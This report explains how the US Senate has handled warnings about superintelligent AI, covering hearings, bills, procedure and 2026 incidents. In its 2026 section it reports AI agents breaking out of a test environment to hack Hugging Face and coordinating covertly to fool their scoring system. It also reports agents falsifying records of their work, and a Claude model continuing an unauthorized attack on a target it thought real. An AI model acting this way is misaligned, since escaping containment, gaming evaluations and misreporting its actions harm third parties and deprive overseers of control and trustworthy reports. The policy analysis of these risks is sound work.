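# How the US Senate responds to warnings about superintelligent AI

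## What superintelligence means and how the Senate makes law

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. AI developers and researchers have told Congress that companies may build it and that people could then lose control of it, which could lead to catastrophe. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten humanity's survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that within a week, lawmakers from both parties had begun several new joint efforts to regulate AI. President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none of the bipartisan safety bills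 then had enough support to reach a vote of the full Senate or House.

### The basic terms

Senate bills define superintelligence differently, but the definitions share the idea of AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks. Computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as chess, but a superintelligent system would outdo them at science, programming, planning and persuasion all at once. Today's best systems are usually called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting a letter to writing software. A model that qualifies as a frontier model this year may not qualify next year, so anyone drafting a statute has to decide how the law will keep up.

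Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. It matters to the argument about superintelligence because each generation could speed up the development of the next, leaving people less time to test current systems before stronger ones arrive.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts with an advisory panel that included nominees from over 30 countries, uses a strict definition. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible," as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). An AI program that deletes the wrong files before its user halts it would not come close to meeting this definition. The definition also doesn't specify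 how control is lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that enough disruption can make people lose control without any machine gaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that people might also give control away on purpose by releasing highly autonomous systems.

Many of the strongest AI systems of late 2026 work as agents, which means they take actions, such as running code, with little human supervision. By the end of 2025, leading systems could already pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists could, though they still failed at some basic tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025, and AI has advanced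 quickly since. The Singapore document, from August 2026, covers research on agents that carry out cyber operations largely on their own and singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos for its skill at offensive hacking. It also finds early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders about recent incidents in which, by their account, swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked into public websites.

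### Three claims that people run together

"AI is dangerous" can mean that AI will cause harm, that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could end human control. These claims need different evidence and call for different laws.

Harm is the easiest to show, because criminals and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and models still give people false information and misleading advice. A senator can accept this and vote for laws against AI-assisted fraud without having any view about superintelligence.

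The bills before Congress define a catastrophe as mass death or very large damage, though each sets its own threshold. Even an obedient AI system could contribute to one by helping a user make a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how much practical obstacles would still hold a novice back.

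Loss of control is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from modeling, theory and laboratory studies. Researchers test for warning signs, such as whether a model can copy itself or will resist being shut down. But models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in the test, so a test that finds no warning signs may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

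Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for outcomes of varying severity, some short of catastrophe. Extinction is therefore a still stronger claim than permanent loss of control. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected that stronger claim in September when he said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Someone could agree with him and still worry that a terrorist might start an epidemic with a chatbot's help.

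The distinction affects which remedies work and what government safety institutes prioritize. A "kill switch," a required way of shutting an AI system down, addresses loss of control but does much less to stop a criminal whose model follows his instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, focuses mainly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas South Korea's AI Safety Institute counts loss of control as part of its job. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts the two institutes and warns that regulators who overrate loss of control may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. It still recommends that they keep monitoring the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

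Lawmakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma." If they act early, they may pass rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. Much of the disagreement in the Senate is about which mistake would be worse.

### How a bill becomes law, and who can stop it

The Senate has 100 members, two from each state. A bill becomes federal law if the Senate and the House of Representatives pass the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides his veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes this process, and at nearly every stage someone can stop a bill.

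**Committee.** After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate normally refers it to the committee whose subject predominates in it. For most AI bills, that is the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Judiciary Committee and the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs also hold hearings on AI. Each committee's chair, a member of the majority party, chooses which bills the committee formally considers. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, so a chair can stop a bill by not taking it up.

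Senators can question AI executives at a hearing without ever voting on a bill, and they can advance a bill without holding a hearing. If witnesses refuse to come, a committee can subpoena them. According to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, the Commerce and Judiciary chairs generally need either a committee vote or the agreement of the ranking member, the senior minority-party senator on the committee, to issue a subpoena. The Homeland Security chair can issue one alone.

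A **markup** is a meeting where a committee's members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. A majority of the committee can stop the bill here but seldom needs to, because committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass. In September, the Commerce chair, Ted Cruz, said his committee was working hard on a possible AI markup and wondered aloud whether the two parties would agree.

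**The floor.** A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar, and many bills stay there until they expire. The majority leader usually decides which bills to bring up, so he can stop a bill by not bringing it up. He has much less power to get one passed. Senators can normally debate the motion to take up a bill, the bill itself and each amendment without limit, and Senate rules don't let a simple majority end that debate. Using delay to prevent a vote is called a filibuster.

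Senators can end a filibuster with a cloture vote. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and for most legislation 60 of the 100 senators must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority. So 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. A contested bill may need two cloture votes, one to start debate and one to end it. Even a bill with 60 supporters can take up days of the Senate's time, and a leader with other priorities may decide the bill isn't worth that time.

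Some Senate business doesn't need 60 votes. The Senate lowered the threshold for nominations in 2013 and 2017, and a procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority pass budget bills. Safety rules for AI companies are a poor fit for reconciliation, which excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A more promising route is to attach an AI measure to another bill, since the Senate often allows amendments on unrelated subjects, though the larger bill must still pass.

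The Senate can also pass a bill by **unanimous consent**, without a recorded vote or the days of waiting, if no senator objects. A single objection blocks this, so a leader who knows one is coming will often not ask. Senators call this a "hold" on the bill.

A single objection has kept AI bills from passing by unanimous consent more than once. On September 16, 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced AI models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he cited recursive self-improvement as one way a model might escape human control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that about two weeks later a Republican objection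 blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. An objection shows only that one senator was unwilling to let a bill pass quickly, although headlines tend to say that the Senate "blocked" it, which suggests that a majority voted against it. The bill survives and can still go through the slower process.

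**The House** must pass the same text as the Senate. Its majority leadership largely decides what comes to a vote, so the Speaker can let a Senate bill expire without one. The House can also amend the bill and send it back. The chambers then exchange versions or appoint a joint committee to work out a compromise. In September, Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

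The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Congress seldom manages this, so sponsors usually need a bill the president will accept, and Trump's opinion of AI regulation matters a great deal. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Just before the November elections he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress, though NPR's *Democrats win the Senate* (2026) also quotes him predicting that the two sides would eventually make deals.

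Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end expires. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors of any AI bill still pending then will have to reintroduce it and start from the beginning.

### Who holds the posts

Republicans have held the Senate majority since the 119th Congress began in January 2025. John Thune of South Dakota is majority leader, and John Barrasso of Wyoming is his deputy, the majority whip. Chuck Schumer of New York leads the Democrats as minority leader. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, is its ranking member.

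Thune and Cruz are working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, so two of the people best placed to stop a competing proposal have one of their own. Cantwell was not part of those negotiations in September. She wants strong federal standards with independent testing and opposes a light-touch approach.

Democrats will take control of the Senate on January 3, with 56 of the 100 seats after the November elections. Schumer will then become majority leader (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*), and Thune will probably stay on as the top Republican. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Cantwell as the expected chair of Commerce and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island as that of Judiciary. Cantwell would then decide which AI bills the Commerce Committee takes up, and Schumer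 would decide which of them to bring to the floor.

Neither of them could get a contested bill past a filibuster without Republican votes. Democrats could try to change the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) found them divided over whether to do it. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) suggests that even a sweeping reform could have little effect before Trump's term ends in January 2029, because he keeps his veto until then.

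## The first round of warnings, 2023 to 2025

Democrats held the Senate in 2023 and 2024, when AI executives and researchers first warned senators about extinction and loss of control, and Chuck Schumer, as majority leader, decided what reached the floor. Senators held hearings, met experts in private and published a policy roadmap, but the full Senate never voted on a bill to prevent an AI catastrophe.

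### Altman asks for a license

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the next spring senators wanted to know how to respond. On May 16, 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists 13 senators as present. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written.

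Altman asked Congress to regulate his industry. When John Kennedy told each witness to name two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Before releasing a model, developers would have to test it for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who then chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

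Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress could require labels on fake images without setting up a licensing scheme. Altman agreed that the models available then didn't need licensing. He wanted it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Blumenthal then read out an old line of Altman's that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Blumenthal called mass unemployment his own biggest nightmare and asked for Altman's. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus objected that Altman had never told them his worst fear, and doubted that it was employment. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," which he said could happen in many ways, but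 he didn't mention extinction. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, a set of notes that an observer posted at the time, remarks that Altman did not correct Blumenthal's misreading.

Other senators also turned to dangers they already knew. Josh Hawley asked about election manipulation, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee about songwriters' royalties, and Amy Klobuchar about false polling places and the survival of local newspapers. Kennedy, who would sponsor the kill switch bill three years later, came closest to discussing catastrophe. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and that many members of Congress didn't understand AI but might rush to regulate it anyway.

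Support for licensing crossed party lines. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and said that an agency with the power to grant and revoke licenses was the simplest answer. IBM's Montgomery instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, answered that those regulators lacked the money and the legal powers. Hirono raised a more basic problem with IBM's approach: the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a law that sorts AI by use may not cover a general-purpose system until someone has misused it.

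### Extinction enters the record

Two weeks later, Altman signed a statement about the risk he hadn't mentioned, human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text of the May 30 statement, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The statement didn't call for any particular law, so a senator could agree with it and still oppose every AI bill.

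When the subcommittee met again on July 25, Blumenthal himself was talking about extinction. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he imagines a superhuman AI that could, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He still counted job losses among the worst nightmares. He had decided that the country needed a regulatory agency, which would also fund research on countermeasures. Seven companies had made safety commitments at the White House days earlier, which he called unspecific and unenforceable. Only five senators attended the hearing, though it was a travel day for many in the Senate.

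Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, divided the risks by when they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present, while models that might threaten humanity on their own were further off. He focused on a risk between the two, that AI would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that models could fill in some of the steps that textbooks and search engines leave out, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. Several developers adopted extra safeguards in 2025, which partly supports his forecast, though they had not shown that their models could supply every missing step.

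Amodei wanted developers to pass safety tests, including tests by government experts, before they could release a new model. He admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage, and told Blumenthal that a regulator would be a rubber stamp without better ways to measure the risks.

Bengio was more worried about control. He and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He asked for licenses, independent audits and much more safety research. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of 100, but he also wanted research on defenses because some people would ignore any rules.

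Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked how people could "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves." He proposed a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and he wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules. He estimated that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into AGI startups, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and argued that no public research program could keep up. The threat of a recall, he argued, would give companies a strong reason to spend their own money on understanding their systems, because a withdrawn product would stay off the market until its maker could prove that the fault would never recur.

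Blumenthal liked most of this but doubted that a pause in development would ever happen, because the industry was in a gold rush. Hawley's greatest fear was that two or three corporations would control AI and become governments unto themselves, and he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. He also doubted that his colleagues would act, saying that in his time in the Senate he had heard a lot of talk about acting on Big Tech but had seen no meaningful legislation reach the floor.

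### Schumer's closed forums

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. In the fall of 2023, he held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts among the participants. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman attended the first forum, along with union and civil rights leaders.

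Some of the guests thought Congress was moving too slowly. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had organized an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* quotes him telling a reporter at the second forum, in October, that Congress needed to "pass the laws."

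The forum on "doomsday scenarios" took place on December 6. Schumer set aside an hour for the risks and an hour for solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) spoke of a superintelligent AI that people might see as a "digital god" and asked whether other countries would hold back if the United States did. He told participants the goal wasn't to cause panic. Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Senators Convene AI Forums* names Senators Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California as attendees, in addition to the four hosts.

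Schumer began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)," the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). He said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* also reported that he found the panelists calmer than the public debate.

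Some of that calm may be due to who was invited. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that the regulatory playbook of the last fifty years wouldn't work. Bengio also attended. But so did the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, whose *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped." Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told senators in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that it was misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, also lists a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture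 capital firm. Because Schumer had brought together people who disagreed, the absence of general alarm among them was weak evidence of how large the risk was.

Schumer (2023) still ended the morning by saying, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, that Congress had to "create and enforce guardrails" against long-term as well as short-term risks. He also wanted the federal government to help speed up research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

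### The $32 billion roadmap

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their roadmap in May 2024. It became known for calling for $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation, a spending level that a national commission on AI and security had earlier recommended. The money would go to research, chip manufacturing programs, computing resources for scientists and modernizing government, among many other things. The list included the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body of the time, but the senators did not specify an amount for it.

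The senators were much more tentative about long-term risk than Schumer had been in December. They encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. In the national security section, they noted that AGI had no agreed definition and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then devise a policy.

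The senators had already heard from more than 150 experts, but they used their roadmap to ask committees to start by establishing what the danger was. Congress had about seven months left before every pending bill expired. There was a case for going slowly, because AGI was hard to define and the roadmap, which two Republicans helped write, had to be acceptable to both parties.

### What became of the proposals

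In September 2023, eight months before the roadmap appeared, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that went further. An independent body would license companies building advanced general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI could sue. Days later their subcommittee heard from Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). The two senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill, but they did have a short bill to deny AI companies the immunity websites have for what their users post. Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass it in December 2023, and Ted Cruz objected.

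Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, tried a narrower approach. In April 2024 he and three colleagues, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models to keep people from using them for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Developers would need a license before releasing such a model. The group filed a bill that December, but it expired about two weeks later, on January 3, 2025, when the Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

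The bill that got furthest, introduced by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar in November 2023, had the least to do with superintelligence. It would have required companies to report how they managed risk when using AI for decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and credit. For more sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, companies would have certified their own compliance with federal standards. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024. The committee also approved a bill from Maria Cantwell, then its chair, that would have made the AI Safety Institute permanent in law but kept its testing voluntary. Schumer brought neither bill to the floor for a vote. Thune and Klobuchar are now working with Cruz on a different AI bill.

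Schumer's forums and the committees' bills failed while Democrats controlled the Senate calendar. The majority had only 51 votes, so a contested bill would have needed at least nine Republicans to get past a filibuster. No AI safety bill got far enough to test whether that many would support it.

### The insiders

In September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley heard from people who had left AI companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told them that many people inside the leading laboratories thought human-level AI could, at worst, lead to human extinction. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. He also testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed the company's security and stolen its most advanced models.

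Saunders's point about security was especially useful to lawmakers because an investigator could check it without relying on a forecast. Former employees have little to gain from making their old company's technology sound powerful, though they may have grievances. Several witnesses wanted legal protection for workers who report dangers. In May 2025, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had become Judiciary chair that year, introduced a bipartisan bill to provide it.

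### Altman returns

Republicans had taken over the Senate by the time Altman next testified, on May 8, 2025. Cruz, now chair of the Commerce Committee, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race." Altman appeared with Smith of Microsoft and the heads of AMD, a chipmaker, and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reported that all four urged senators to help streamline policy for AI projects. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift" by the industry toward a hands-off approach. When Cruz asked how a European-style system of government approval before release would affect the American lead, Altman said it would be disastrous.

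Altman's position in 2025 was only partly consistent with what he had said in 2023. He had told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for AGI and not for the models of the day, but he had also told Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests before deployment, which is a form of approval before release. In 2025 he gave Cruz a reason to reject such approval altogether, although OpenAI's models had become much more capable over those two years. A senator who had relied on Altman's 2023 testimony to argue for a licensing agency could no longer cite OpenAI's support.

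But the Senate did not always side with the industry. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws, and in September Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to require testing of advanced models.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, also signed this much stronger one. So did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement that AI might cause extinction, but they did not sign the call for a ban, which would have stopped the work their companies were doing.

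### The tally

Senators held many more AI hearings than these. Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023) counted the July 2023 session as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. But the totals for 2023 to 2025 are small without the hearings and bills on narrower subjects such as copyright and deepfakes.

| | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Senate sessions on catastrophic risk | At least 4 | Judiciary hearings in May 2023, July 2023 and September 2024; the December 2023 forum |
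| Major public statements | 3 | The pause letter, the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition |
| Bills | At least 6 | AI companies' immunity, Thune-Klobuchar, the AI Safety Institute, the Romney group, whistleblowers, compulsory testing |
| Committee approvals | At least 2 | Thune-Klobuchar and the AI Safety Institute, both in July 2024 |
| Votes of the full Senate on these bills | 0 | |
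| Laws requiring AI developers to guard against catastrophe | 0 | |

Congress did pass some AI legislation. In May 2025 Trump signed a law, introduced by Cruz and Klobuchar, against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. The annual defense bill, which he signed that December, directed the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, but placed no duty on the companies trying to build it.

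## The 2026 warnings that senators cite

Before 2026, most warnings senators heard about losing control of AI were forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic reported that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. By mid-September, a departing Anthropic researcher and the company's chief executive had warned of much worse to come. Senators have cited both the incidents and the forecasts, often for different purposes.

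### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped a controlled test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills with their usual safeguards reduced. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* quotes OpenAI calling this "an unprecedented cyber incident." Hugging Face had reported the attack the week before, and its cofounder Clement Delangue said it had suspected a frontier lab because the attacking agent was so sophisticated.

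METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days, along with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarizes their findings. More than 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how to fool the system that scored their performance. Some also falsified records of what they had done. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

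Most earlier evidence about loss of control came from theory and laboratory studies. In this incident, hundreds of agents worked together against their developer's restrictions without being told to. But it fell well short of loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI could still stop its models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

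OpenAI published a fuller report on August 26, in which it called the breach a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). A research model that OpenAI used only internally had done most of the hacking. The company stressed that the test conditions didn't reflect its normal products and that no customer data was affected. It also admitted that an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). METR looked mainly at July 7 to 13 and did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behavior, so the public must rely mostly on the company's account of when it knew.

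Security specialists drew different lessons. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said laboratories and government evaluators needed ways to contain such systems and alert their victims, but none existed. Matt Suiche of Tolmo, another security company, said technology available outside the leading laboratories could already carry out similar breaches. If Suiche is right, a law that covers only the largest developers would miss part of the danger.

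### Anthropic finds its own cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, added a fourth case, from January. By then, Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

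OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, whereas a setup error left Anthropic's models connected to the real internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. But Hamit also reports that one model continued its attack after recognizing that its target was probably real, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Another model stopped when it recognized that its own target was probably real.

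### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprinted it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They gave no dates or probabilities, and did not mention extinction or Hugging Face.

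The signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. But *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by 6abc, said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. A senator who opposed a slowdown could still have supported the letter's actual request.

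Press reports give different totals because the number of signatories kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. In an early tally that thezvi reprinted, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation. The letter therefore shows that many prominent people in the industry were worried, but not what most employees thought.

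Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned the Senate in 2023 about loss of control, thought the letter was still "softpedaling." He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the recent hacking or the replacement of humanity. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. The ambiguity may also have made the letter less useful to senators. In press coverage of their own September letters and interviews, senators cited Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned that month, but did not cite this letter.

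### Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic on September 8 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a thread on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that executives and senior researchers used measured words with the press but expressed fear in private. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

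The line about the end of the decade describes what developers believe and gives no probability. Coxon's evidence was what he had heard from colleagues and the progress he had seen. Two current Anthropic researchers publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, according to Fortune (2026).

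Hubinger's warning covers the decade to 2036, so it does not confirm Coxon's deadline of around 2030. NDTV also quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger and Marks made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, but the views of three people don't show what AI developers in general believe.

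Coxon asked little of government in the posts that news outlets quoted. His closest remark to a policy proposal was that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

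Most people learned of the thread through the press, which often changed it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* put "kill us all in a decade" in quotation marks, a deadline about six years later than Coxon's. The writer may have confused his words with Hubinger's. PBS softened the claim, reporting that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Axios made the claim more direct, writing in its own summary that the researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans this decade. It didn't mention that Coxon was describing what developers believed. Anyone who repeats the Axios version has to defend a forecast, but Coxon's sentence is true if the developers hold that belief, even if they are wrong about AI.

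### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do.

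Amodei acknowledged that no one had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is more specific than Coxon's, and people can judge it much sooner, since the period ends in September 2027. But if companies fix the faults in time, the takeover may never happen, even if Amodei was right about the danger.

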